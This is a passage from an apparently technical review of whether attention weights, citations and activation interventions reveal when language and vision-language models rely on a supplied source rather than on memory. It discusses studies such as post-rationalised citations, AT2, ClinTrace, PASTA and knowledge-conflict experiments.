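The signed score was the worst predictor of the model's choice, but its direction worked best for changing that choice. Length was an excellent predictor, yet changing length without a sign switched no answers and damaged other behaviour. A measure of the state can therefore correlate with the choice without providing a useful way to change it.

Even the best vector failed to switch 86 of the 110 answers. Its lead over the answer gradient also varied, and on a set of 120 questions, the margin shifts they produced in Llama's late layers differed by less than 0.04. The stronger argument for the learned direction is that it did less harm elsewhere. It also worked in longer answers. Adding the vector to another model, OLMo-2-7B, raised the share of claims drawn from the context from 12.5% to 51.0%.

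Yu and colleagues also tested whether the signed score can identify texts a model saw during training, which might help find passages it could have memorised. In five Pythia models, the AUC was between 0.505 and 0.510, where 0.5 is chance. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.508, but that experiment could reliably detect only an AUC of 0.570 or more, so it might have missed a weaker signal. Even if the score did identify training texts, that would not show that the model remembered them or used that memory in an answer.

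### Citations and post-rationalisation

Many systems attach citations to their answers, and readers may treat a citation as they would high attention on a passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies text that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim as a result, the sentence caused the claim but doesn't support it.

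People usually judge a citation by whether the source supports the answer, and software that checks this is unreliable. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, found that one automatic scorer had an AUC of 0.90 on a dataset of short claims and 0.53 on one of long answers. Even a perfect scorer would show only that the document agrees with the answer, not that the model relied on it.

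*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. In the paper's example, a model asked for Germany's capital might remember "Berlin", then look for a document that supports this answer and cite it. The researchers call this post-rationalisation, because the citation is correct but the model had already produced the answer from memory.

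They looked for this in Command-R+, a Cohere model specially trained to answer from documents. Its prompt template has it choose documents to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write the answer with citations. The researchers took short phrases the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", appended each one to a different document, and ran the model again. The model shouldn't cite a document for a bare phrase with no factual claim around it.

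The model produced the old phrase again in 63 to 70% of cases. It cited the altered document for 12% of phrases when that document was random, 57% when the model had classified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The much lower rate for random documents shows that the model wasn't just matching words.

The experiment by Wallat and colleagues shows that the model often cites a document containing little more than the right phrase on the right topic. This doesn't establish their claim that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised. The model could have taken the answer from another document and also cited one it didn't use, or the added phrase could have influenced the answer. As the researchers acknowledge, the test assumes that the extra text doesn't change where the model gets its answer, and checking that would require looking at its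 internal states.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a supporting document or an irrelevant one, and told it to cite only a document it had used. After the answer, they compared the logit of the bracket that opens a citation with the logit of the full stop that would end the sentence. They then patched activations between the two runs and calculated how much of the change in this comparison each patch reproduced.

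The strongest early effects came from the country's name. A feed-forward layer near the input changed the vector at "Uganda" in the document, and this information reached "Uganda" in the question. Patching only the vector at the second "Uganda" could restore or break the tendency to cite, although the question's wording was identical in both runs. Many attention heads and feed-forward layers in the middle of the network also contributed. Disrupting one head removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single head was enough to produce it.

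The vector at the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss infer that whether the model cites may depend on a process that matches names between the document and question and runs alongside answering. Their interventions fit this explanation. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on whether answers were correct, and weakening others by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.

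The experiment's design favoured this finding. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was one of the main differences between the two runs. A fairer test would also include a document that mentions Uganda but doesn't name its capital. Van Dort and Heuss studied one model and didn't trace how it produces the answer, so they can't tell how far answering and citing share the same components.

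Overdetermination also makes the definition of a faithful citation hard to apply. If the model would have answered "Berlin" without the document, removing the document doesn't change its answer, so the citation looks unfaithful even if the model copied the word from the document. Wallat and colleagues propose changing the relevant information in the document instead. A faithful model should then change either its statement or the evidence it uses. A model that switches to "Munich" when the document is edited to give that answer would pass, but so would one that had memorised "Berlin" and used the document only to check it.

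## How far attention predicts and controls the use of a source

Attention weights take almost no extra compute to obtain, since the model computes them anyway while it writes. Editing a passage or deleting its sentences requires extra runs, and a probe needs training. Attention weights would be useful even if they explained nothing, as long as they predicted the result of a slower test. Some recent methods predict such results quite well, mostly by learning which heads to use instead of averaging over all of them.

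### Learning which heads to use

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used attention to detect statements that the supplied text doesn't support. While a model writes, each head divides its attention between the context and the words the model has already written. For each head, they calculate the lookback ratio

$$r = \frac{\bar a_{\text{context}}}{\bar a_{\text{context}} + \bar a_{\text{new}}}$$

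where $\bar a_{\text{context}}$ is the average weight on a context token and $\bar a_{\text{new}}$ is the average weight on a newly written one. Suppose 500 context tokens receive 0.50 of a head's attention and 20 new tokens receive 0.10. The averages are 0.001 and 0.005, so the ratio is 0.17, even though the context has five times the total mass.

A linear classifier takes each head's ratio, averaged over a stretch of the answer, and learns from labelled examples which ratios go with unsupported statements. It did about as well as a detector that used the model's full hidden states. A classifier trained on a model with 7 billion parameters also worked on one with 13 billion. When Chuang and colleagues used the classifier to choose between possible continuations, hallucinations in one set of news summaries fell by 9.6%.

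The labels in this work record whether the context supports a statement, not whether the model relied on the context.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, trained on reliance itself. Their method is AT2, which did better than gradients in the hidden-password test. It scores each part $s_i$ of the context, such as a token or a sentence, by

$$w_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, m_{lh}(s_i), \qquad m_{lh}(s_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t \in Y}\sum_{j \in s_i} a^{(l,h)}_{t,j}$$

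where $Y$ is the set of positions in the response. The quantity $m_{lh}(s_i)$ is one head's attention mass on that part, averaged over the response. Plain attention mass gives every head the same coefficient, whereas AT2 learns a separate $\theta_{lh}$ for each.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, hiding a random selection of about half the tokens each time. They recorded how probable the original response remained, then adjusted the coefficients to maximise the correlation between these probabilities and the summed scores of the visible tokens. The coefficients have to be learned only once for each model.

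Learned coefficients can reverse the ranking given by average attention, as an example with invented numbers shows. One head gives 0.30 of its attention to sentence A and 0.05 to sentence B, and another gives 0.05 to A and 0.60 to B. The average is higher for B, at 0.325 compared with 0.175 for A. With learned coefficients of 2.0 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, A scores 0.605 and B scores 0.16. In a real case, a model gave the length of a field goal from an American football report. One of its heads attended strongly to the three field-goal distances, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

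Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of summaries and questions. They measured how far the response's log-probability dropped when they deleted the five highest-scoring parts, and how accurately the scores ranked random deletions by their effect. AT2 consistently beat gradients and average attention. It performed about as well as a ContextCite-style model fitted separately to each response using a substantial number of deletions, even for Phi, where average attention was quite inaccurate. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task in question.

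Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Fitting each response separately takes at least 32 runs for similar quality, so AT2 takes less compute overall only after roughly 2,000 responses. Once trained, it needs very little compute per response. Many fast implementations of attention don't store the weights, but even recomputing them took less than half the time of a single run.

This is the best evidence that attention weights contain usable information about reliance, but it doesn't show that AT2 can separate reading from recall. AT2 is trained to maximise correlation within each example, and correlation ignores scale. Suppose hiding the key sentence lowers the probability of one answer from 0.99 to 0.02, and that of a memorised answer from 0.99 to 0.97. A set of scores that ranks the sentences correctly can fit both cases equally well. AT2 can therefore identify the sentence that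 mattered most without showing whether the passage mattered much.

### Audits of clinical summaries

A hospital that uses a model to summarise records would like to know where each sentence came from and which sentences to check. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, tried to get both from attention without any training. Their system, ClinTrace, averages the attention weights over all layers and heads. It assigns each generated token to the source sentence with the largest attention mass, and cites a source sentence if enough tokens of the output sentence are assigned to it. It then combines the largest masses for the output sentence's tokens into a groundedness score.

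The tests used two models, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B and the medical HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, on summaries of radiology reports and of conversations between doctors and patients. On text-only cases, the attention-based citations had F1 scores between 88% and 97%. Citations that the models wrote themselves, and citations chosen by text similarity, scored between 29% and 42%, not much better than random ones.

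These are strong results for plain averaging, which did badly in other settings. But the reference citations came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which picked the source sentences that support each output sentence. The scores therefore measure how well the method finds supporting sentences, not whether the model relied on them. Yan and colleagues describe their method as correlational.

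The groundedness score was less reliable. The same judge marked about 38% of the output sentences as not fully supported, and the table shows how well two scores separated these sentences from the rest.

| Model | AUC, groundedness from attention | AUC, text similarity | Supported sentences, all output | Supported sentences, least grounded fifth withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.767 | 0.764 | 61.7% | 72.6% |
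| Qwen3-8B | 0.586 | 0.697 | 62.2% | about 64 to 65% |

For the medical model, attention was useful, but no more so than a separate text-similarity model that compares the sentence with the source and ignores how the summary was generated. For Qwen3, only one of six ways of combining the token scores did clearly better than chance, and the table shows that one. Yan and colleagues suggest that medical training made attention more informative, but the comparison can't establish this because HuatuoGPT builds on an earlier Qwen model and so differs from Qwen3 in more than its medical training.

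The score also relies on surprisingly little attention. In HuatuoGPT's correctly cited sentences, the groundedness score averaged 0.021, so the winning source sentence typically received about 2% of the attention. In wrongly cited sentences, the average was 0.006. Both levels would look negligible on a heat-map, but the difference between them helps distinguish correct citations from wrong ones.

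Patient records are a favourable case for using attention to explain outputs, because a model can't have memorised what a particular patient told a doctor last week. General medical knowledge may still lead it to add something plausible that isn't in the record.

### Notes that agents read

An agent is a language model that acts in several steps, for example by operating a simulated kitchen. Many agents keep notes on earlier tasks and put the relevant ones back into the prompt. Researchers call these notes the agent's memory, but they count as a source here because they are text in the prompt.

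In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured attention to find out which notes an agent used. They first chose five attention heads that attended strongly to the right note before a key decision. They then divided each set of notes into segments, one for each step of the earlier task, and recorded how much those heads attended to each segment before every new step.

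Two masking tests support this measure. Disabling the highest-scoring heads removed most of the benefit of having notes, but disabling random heads had only a small effect. Hong and colleagues also found that removing the 20% of segments with the highest peak attention clearly lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's task performance, while removing the 20% with the lowest hardly changed it. The segment test removes parts of the source itself, so it bears directly on whether the model relies on that source. It would be stronger with a comparison against segments chosen by their similarity to the task, since removing those might do just as much harm.

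The records also contain cases where the agent attended to the right segment and still acted wrongly. One agent that had to heat a mug attended to the segment about heating, but that segment also contained misleading wording about opening the microwave, and the agent opened the microwave instead. High attention correctly indicated that the agent was using the segment, but the agent used the wrong part of it.

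Hong and colleagues used such records to rewrite the notes. One language model located the error, and another used the attention scores to choose the edit. The table gives average task scores on three benchmarks for the original notes, for edits made without the attention-guided stage, and for the full method.

| Agent and benchmark | Original notes | Edited without the attention stage | Full method |
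| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ALFWorld (household tasks) | 70.9 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ScienceWorld (experiments) | 67.7 | 68.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, WebShop (shopping) | 51.0 | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 26.1 | 37.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ScienceWorld | 76.2 | 80.3 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WebShop | 41.5 | 54.9 | 63.3 |

The full method performed best in every case. But removing the attention stage also removed the second language model, so some of the difference may come from having another model check the edit. Testing a version that gives the second model shuffled attention scores would settle this.

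More attention to stored entries does not always help an agent. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness the Memory*, varied how many entries went into the prompt. In questions about long conversations, adding entries shifted attention to them from the rest of the task text. Their share of attention rose from 0.05 to 0.66, and accuracy improved. In household tasks, their share rose from 0.34 to 0.44, and the agent succeeded less often. The answer to a question is in the retrieved conversation, whereas the next household action depends on what the agent can see now.

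This evidence is only suggestive, because Huang and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-8B but ran the household comparison on a larger Qwen model. Longer retrieved text would also receive more total attention even if no single token received more.

### Predicting failures in long prompts

The largest direct comparison between attention and success at reading is Liu's experiment with hidden codes, which covers 126,473 trials on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Liu held the prompt length and the position of the sentence containing the code constant, and varied the surrounding text. In one condition, this text was neutral filler, such as random words. In another, it was sentences of the same form that gave codes for other things or, in some cases, a different code for the same thing.

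The loss in each trial is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the right code and $p_{\text{short}}$ is its probability when the prompt contains no surrounding text. Liu then compared how well two quantities predict the loss: the logarithm of $1/a^*$, where $a^*$ is the attention mass on the hidden sentence, and the logarithm of the prompt's length. The table covers prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. A rival is a sentence that gives the same thing a different code.

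| Model | Variance explained by attention | Variance explained by length | Mean loss, no rival | Mean loss, at least one rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35% | 3% | 0.18 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% | 5% | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 41% | 7% | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 35% | 2% | 0.06 | 2.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 8% | 0.34 | 3.24 |

Attention predicted the loss far better than length in every model. A loss of 2.24 means the probability of the right code fell to about a tenth of its original value. Neutral filler did almost no harm in most models. Sentences of the same form about other things also had little effect, and the number of these sentences Liu added explained at most 0.3% of the variance.

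Rivals account for most of the pattern. In prompts without one, accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00, and attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variance in the small losses that remained. With at least one rival, accuracy fell to between 0.25 and 0.52. Checking whether the prompt gives two codes for the same river could therefore predict many of the failures without looking inside the model. Attention adds information beyond this check. Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival, yet in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens attention still explained about a third of the variance in two models, while length explained 2 to 3%.

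In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention mass on the hidden sentence fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. Attention to the sentence could fall to about half its level in a short prompt before the answers suffered. A drop from 0.7 to 0.4 would look serious on a heat-map but change almost nothing, while a further drop of the same size could ruin the answer. The point at which the loss starts to rise differs between models.

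Liu didn't change the attention weights directly, so the weights could plausibly predict the loss without being its whole cause. A rival sentence takes attention from the right code, but it also gives the heads a wrong code to copy. Low attention on the right sentence is then partly a sign that a wrong code is present elsewhere.

Because the codes are invented, the study doesn't test attention against memory. The model has no memorised knowledge that could supply the right code when attention fails or lead it to a particular wrong one. If the hidden sentence said that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the loss could stay near zero however little attention the sentence got.

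### Prediction and control

In the results on codes and summaries, attention predicts use, since the model tends to use the source well when attention to it is high. The claim that attention controls use is stronger and has two parts. An attention path is necessary if blocking it changes the answer, and attention is sufficient if raising it brings the source's content into the answer.

A path can be necessary for an answer even when extra attention along it isn't enough to produce that answer. In the earlier example with invented logits, "Rome" had 3.0 from copying heads and 1.0 from memory, while "Paris" had 0.5 from copying heads and 5.0 from memory. Blocking the copying heads removes most of the support for "Rome". But raising their output by a fifth gives totals of 4.6 for "Rome" and 5.6 for "Paris", so the model still answers "Paris".

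### Raising attention

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised attention to function words (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks). They suspected that these words pass information along a sentence in short steps. They added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers. With $\delta = 2$, the average attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B.

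This brought little or no benefit. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.0 percentage points. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones, so the net effect was near zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly reflects what a model does rather than determining it.

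The experiment is too weak to support such a broad conclusion. All four models are small, and the two Llama models had only two random seeds each. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results are at distances of 40 to 90. They report the outcome as a change in "degradation", a term they also use for the decline of attention with distance, so it isn't clear how directly this outcome measures prediction quality.

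The increase is also smaller than the formula suggests. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so a head that gave function words 30% of its attention would give them 76%. A rise of 16 to 24% would make sense if function words already held most of the attention, but little attention would then have been left to redirect.

Most importantly, the boosted tokens didn't hold the answer. Copying the vector of a comma or "of" more strongly doesn't give the model a name or date it lacked. The result is evidence against the idea that attention to function words limits these models, but it is only weak evidence about what would happen if a head attended more to "Rome".

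Dangal and Shakya also ran a retrieval test, in which a model was given four facts about invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. As the distance grew from 5 to 80 tokens, average attention fell by 90% in Llama-3.2-1B and by 82% in OPT-1.3B. At 80 tokens, Llama ranked the right name first in 58.5% of trials and OPT in 84.0%. The model whose attention fell further did worse, which is what attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya present the result as the opposite.

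Another comparison in the same data provides stronger support. At 10 tokens, Llama scored 35.5% and OPT 36.0%. Both scores rose as the distance grew, even though average attention fell. The spacing between the facts changed along with the distance, so this isn't a clean test either.

Researchers have had more success steering attention towards text that matters for the task. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, a method in which a user marks part of the prompt. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights on everything else by a small factor, such as 0.01, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the marked text had 0.10 of a head's attention, it now has $0.10/(0.10 + 0.009) = 0.92$. On tasks that included following formatting instructions and using new facts that contradict learned ones, PASTA raised the average accuracy of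 LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, by 22%.

A successor, AutoPASTA, does not need a user to mark the text. In *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had the model pick out the key sentences first, then steered its attention to them while it answered.

PASTA differs from the experiment on function words in almost every respect that should matter. It makes a much larger change to attention, confines it to heads chosen because steering them helps, and directs it at text with the needed content. Models also reproduced poem titles when Kahardipraja and colleagues raised the attention of copying heads, which fits the same pattern. Attention can be enough to bring content into an answer if the right heads attend to the right tokens. These results do not make ordinary attention mass a measure of reliance, because a weight of 0.92 in selected heads is far higher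 than the average over all heads would normally be.

### Blocking attention

Tests that block attention give clearer results than most attempts to raise it. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens, but Not Without Attending to Their Context*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a very simple case of reading, in which Qwen3-8B receives a prompt that states a name, such as "Einstein", and asks for it. They used 100 famous names in five short templates.

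Blocking the final position from attending to the name almost always made the model fail to give it, so this path was necessary. Blocking eight neighbouring layers at a time caused few or no failures in the first half of the network and many in the second half, except in a region around layer 24. A researcher who tested only that region might conclude that the model hardly needed the name.

Another block let the final position attend to the name but stopped the other words in the prompt from doing so. The model then often gave a different form of the right name, such as "George" when the prompt said "Orwell". "George" isn't in the prompt, so the model must have supplied it from memory, even though the final position could still attend to "Orwell". An attention map could show high attention to "Orwell" without showing that the word in the answer came from elsewhere.

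In two of the templates, this block led mostly to wrong names or to answers with no name at all. When asked which item in a list was a person's name, the model answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". The final position's attention to the name had fallen sharply in the late layers. He and colleagues then restored that attention to its earlier level, and almost all the answers again referred to the right person, though not always in the exact wording. Restoring attention was sufficient because the name was still stored at its own position and only the attention needed to collect it was missing.

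Reordering a prompt is a natural version of the same experiment, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models got 69.3% right when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options, about the same as with no passage.

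When the passage came last, the final position could attend to both the passage and the options, but the models made almost no use of the passage. Ok and Lee explain that the options' vectors had formed before the passage appeared, so any comparison between the two had to happen in one step at the end. Copying in the options' vectors from a run with the passage first raised accuracy to 60.5%, and repeating the options after the passage raised it to 62.8%, which fits this explanation. A heat-map for the final position therefore covers only one of the places where a model has to attend to the passage.

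They also tested the path directly by keeping the passage first and blocking the options from attending to it, which lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. The size of this drop should be interpreted cautiously, because 42.5% is well below the 54.5% that the models reached with the passage last, where the options couldn't attend to it either.

The gap is largest for SciQ, a set of science questions that models can often answer from memory. The models scored 94.2% on it with the passage first, 86.9% with the passage last and 60.9% with the block. If the block only hid the passage from the options, the models should still have been able to answer from memory about as often as before. Part of the difference may arise because a passage that comes last can attend to the options, which it cannot do in the blocked version. But the block probably also disrupted the models in ways unrelated to the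 passage's content.

### Why masking is an imperfect test

Liu's comparison of hidden and visible filler controls for this kind of disturbance. Some earlier researchers used only hidden filler to measure the effect of length, and concluded from the drop in accuracy that length alone harms performance.

On the code task, hiding the filler harmed Qwen2.5-1.5B more as the prompt grew longer. Accuracy was 0.93 at 8,000 tokens, 0.73 at 24,000 and 0.52 at 32,000, but never fell below 0.96 when the filler was visible. Liu attributes the failure to the long gap that hidden filler leaves between the positions of visible tokens, because the training data contained no such gaps. The same masking harmed the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B much less, so one can't subtract the same correction for every model.

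The control also helps with general-knowledge questions, where the effects are smaller. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of them correctly without filler, 57.5% with visible filler and 53.9% with hidden filler. From the hidden-filler result alone, length would appear to lower the score by 5.2 points, but the drop was only 1.6 points when the model could see the filler. Visible filler isn't always harmless, since padding with blank space lowered the score to 36.0%.

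The method of blocking attention also matters. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a name and two other tokens. He and colleagues set the blocked token's weight to zero after the softmax, which would leave 0.3 and 0.1. The other tokens would contribute as much as before, but the weights would sum to only 0.4, so the head's output may be unusually small. Ok and Lee blocked attention before the softmax, which would give the other tokens weights of 0.75 and 0.25. These sum to 1 as usual, but the head would copy two and a half times as much from tokens that may be irrelevant. With either method, the answer could change because the name is missing, but it could also change because the output is weak in the first case or because of the extra content in the second.

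To help distinguish the loss of a necessary path from general damage, researchers can block an equally long stretch of irrelevant text or replace the important text with something neutral that the model can still see. Hong and colleagues disabled random heads and removed low-attention segments, which served the same purpose.

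## Attention to images and answers from memory

The source in a prompt can also be a picture. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and asks which country it is in. The model needs the photograph to identify the tower, but nothing in the photograph names the country, so "France" has to come from memory. A heat-map that is bright over the tower would correctly mark what the model used to identify it, but the answer would still be a memorised fact.

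### How a vision-language model reads an image

*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. The model cuts the image into a grid of small patches. A vision transformer, or encoder, turns the patches into vectors, and an adapter converts these into image tokens that the language model reads alongside the text. Each image token keeps its place in the grid, so software can draw the attention weights over the image.

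The encoder processes all patches together, so one patch's vector can contain information from another before the language model computes any attention weights. The BiLSTM classifiers had the same problem with neighbouring words. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) applied causal tracing to vision encoders and found that tokens with a large effect on the answer often lay outside the target region. A heat-map that highlights the background could therefore correctly show which tokens affected the answer.

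Attention mass can be calculated for images as it is for text, with image tokens as the source. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) calculate one mass for the whole image and another for the tokens whose patches overlap a human-drawn box around the evidence. They average over all heads in a chosen set of layers. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking began reasoning about images from one benchmark, the average mass was 0.172 on the image and 0.024 on the evidence, so the evidence received about a seventh of the attention on the image.

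Both numbers depend on the choice of layers. Raghu and Pandev chose the layers whose attention best separated evidence patches from other patches in 100 annotated images, which for this model were layers 0 to 5. Berger and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a closely related model with different final training. They chose two heads in layer 22 because the heads' attention to objects mentioned in the model's reasoning correlated with correct answers. Both selection rules are reasonable, but they led to very different parts of the two networks.

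### Attention to the evidence when the answer is wrong

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, asked whether vision-language models answer wrongly because they don't attend to the evidence. They measured relative attention per token, which is the same as the attention ratio. A value of 0.6 for a group of tokens means that tokens in the group get, on average, 60% as much attention as the average token in the whole input.

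In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, image tokens received less attention per token than text tokens at every depth, but the difference narrowed in deeper layers. The first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image. Layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated their attention on a few patches that mostly matched the evidence.

Liu and colleagues then separated correct answers from incorrect ones and compared attention inside and outside boxes that people had drawn around the evidence. In the deeper layers of several model families, image tokens inside the boxes received much more attention than those outside, even when the answer was wrong, so attention to the right region is not enough to produce a correct answer.

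Liu and colleagues describe this as "seeing but not believing", which is a stronger claim than the attention weights support. A weight shows where a head copied from, but not whether the vector there encoded the text well enough to be read. If a patch contains print too small for the encoder to resolve, a head can attend to it strongly and still get no useful information.

Their next experiment bears on this question. It uses the model's attention to highlight the evidence, in four steps:

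1. Run the model once on the image and question, and average the attention in the 10% of layers that best locate evidence.
2. Replace any patch score more than ten times as high as all its neighbours' with their average, which removes isolated peaks.
3. Smooth the resulting map.
4. Darken the parts of the image with low scores, then ask the question again.

The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over four datasets in which models read text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs.

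| Model | Source of the attention map | Original image | Highlighted image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 83.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Itself | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Itself | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Itself | 56.6 | 61.2 |
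| Gemma-3-27B | Itself | 69.3 | 75.3 |

The average gain was 5.67 points. Highlighting adds no detail to the picture, so at least some of the original errors came from poor use of evidence that the encoder could process. But four of the models used an attention map from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because extracting their own attention took too much computer memory. Their gains show that the map was useful, but not that those models had attended to the right place themselves. The other four used their own attention maps and gained about 5.5 points on average, which is better evidence that models attended to the right place.

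The prompt also changed for highlighted images, with an added instruction to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. This instruction alone could raise exact-match scores, since a model that copies the printed wording is more likely to match the reference answer. A separate instruction to focus on the relevant evidence changed scores by less than one point, but it didn't include the requirement to use the picture's own words.

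### Wrong answers that don't come from memory

Liu and colleagues show one error in which a model connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", although the image didn't support this. They suggest that the two terms often appear together in training text, which would make this a case of memory outweighing the image. A memorised alternative isn't needed to explain other errors, in which the model refused to answer although the evidence was there, or gave only part of the answer.

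Memory is an unlikely source of the answers to many of these questions. A model can't have memorised the total on a receipt it has never encountered. If it gives the wrong total, it may have misread a digit or copied the number from the next line. The tests that remove or edit a passage also work for images. If the model gives the same wrong answer without the image, memory is a plausible source, though a guess or a bias towards common answers could produce the same answer.

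The shape of an attention map is also a poor guide to correctness. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether sharply focused attention means a reliable answer. In 3,090 examples from three families of models, two measures of the map's structure had correlations of 0.001 and −0.012 with correctness. Masking the top 30% of patches still lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points, so the models did need content from those patches.

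*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports a similar result: a classifier trained on 11 features of the attention map predicted whether an answer was correct only 52 to 55% of the time, close to chance. In a separate test on a single architecture, a more complex classifier reached an AUC of 0.725. The maps can contain some information about correctness, but a reader can't extract it by judging how sharp they look.

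### A picture or a name in a knowledge conflict

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested memory directly. They began each prompt with a false statement in text, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Japan, followed by the subject of the question, as either a name or a picture, and then the question. The two versions differed only in how they presented the subject.

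The researchers assembled 37,970 pairs of a subject and a false statement about it: 2,856 for celebrities, 16,230 for buildings and 18,884 for artworks. For each of seven models, they kept only the pairs where the model could identify the subject in the picture and gave the correct fact both when shown the name and when shown the picture. This removed over 90% of the pairs but left more than 1,000 for every model. Another language model then judged whether each answer matched the remembered fact, the false statement or neither.

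The table shows the percentage of answers that came from memory for the three kinds of fact with the largest differences.

| Model | Occupation: name | Occupation: picture | Country of building: name | Country of building: picture | Artist: name | Artist: picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 | 24.6 | 2.2 | 83.0 | 5.6 | 37.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.6 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 13.1 | 6.7 |
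| Ministral-3-8B | 48.9 | 77.2 | 88.8 | 98.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 59.8 | 74.5 | 91.1 | 98.3 | 37.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6 | 60.7 | 21.8 | 34.8 | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 42.9 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 24.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.4 | 21.6 | 35.2 | 55.5 | 14.5 | 24.5 |

For all three kinds of fact, six of the seven models answered from memory more often when the prompt used a picture instead of a name. Gemma-3-12B had the largest gap. On 224 questions about a building's country, it answered from memory 5 times when the prompt named the building and 186 times when the prompt showed a picture of it.

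The gap was small or absent for some other facts. For birth years, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory 2.9% of the time, whether it was given a name or a picture. The results for architects are less certain because few pairs survived the filter, only ten for Ministral-3-8B. The models were prompted to use both the context and their own knowledge, so answering from memory didn't go against their instructions.

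### How early attention can switch memory off

Paraselli and colleagues looked for the cause in the feed-forward layers at the subject's tokens, which are usually thought to supply memorised facts. They measured the margin between the two answers as the log-probability of the memorised answer minus that of the answer in the context. They did this for the smallest model they tested in each family, on the three kinds of fact in the table.

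They first ablated the feed-forward layers at the tokens of the name or picture, five neighbouring layers at a time. With pictures, this moved the margin strongly towards the answer in the context. The effect was largest in early layers for Qwen and Gemma and in layers 9 to 14 for Ministral. The same ablation had much less effect with names, so these layers supported the memorised answer mainly when the prompt showed a picture.

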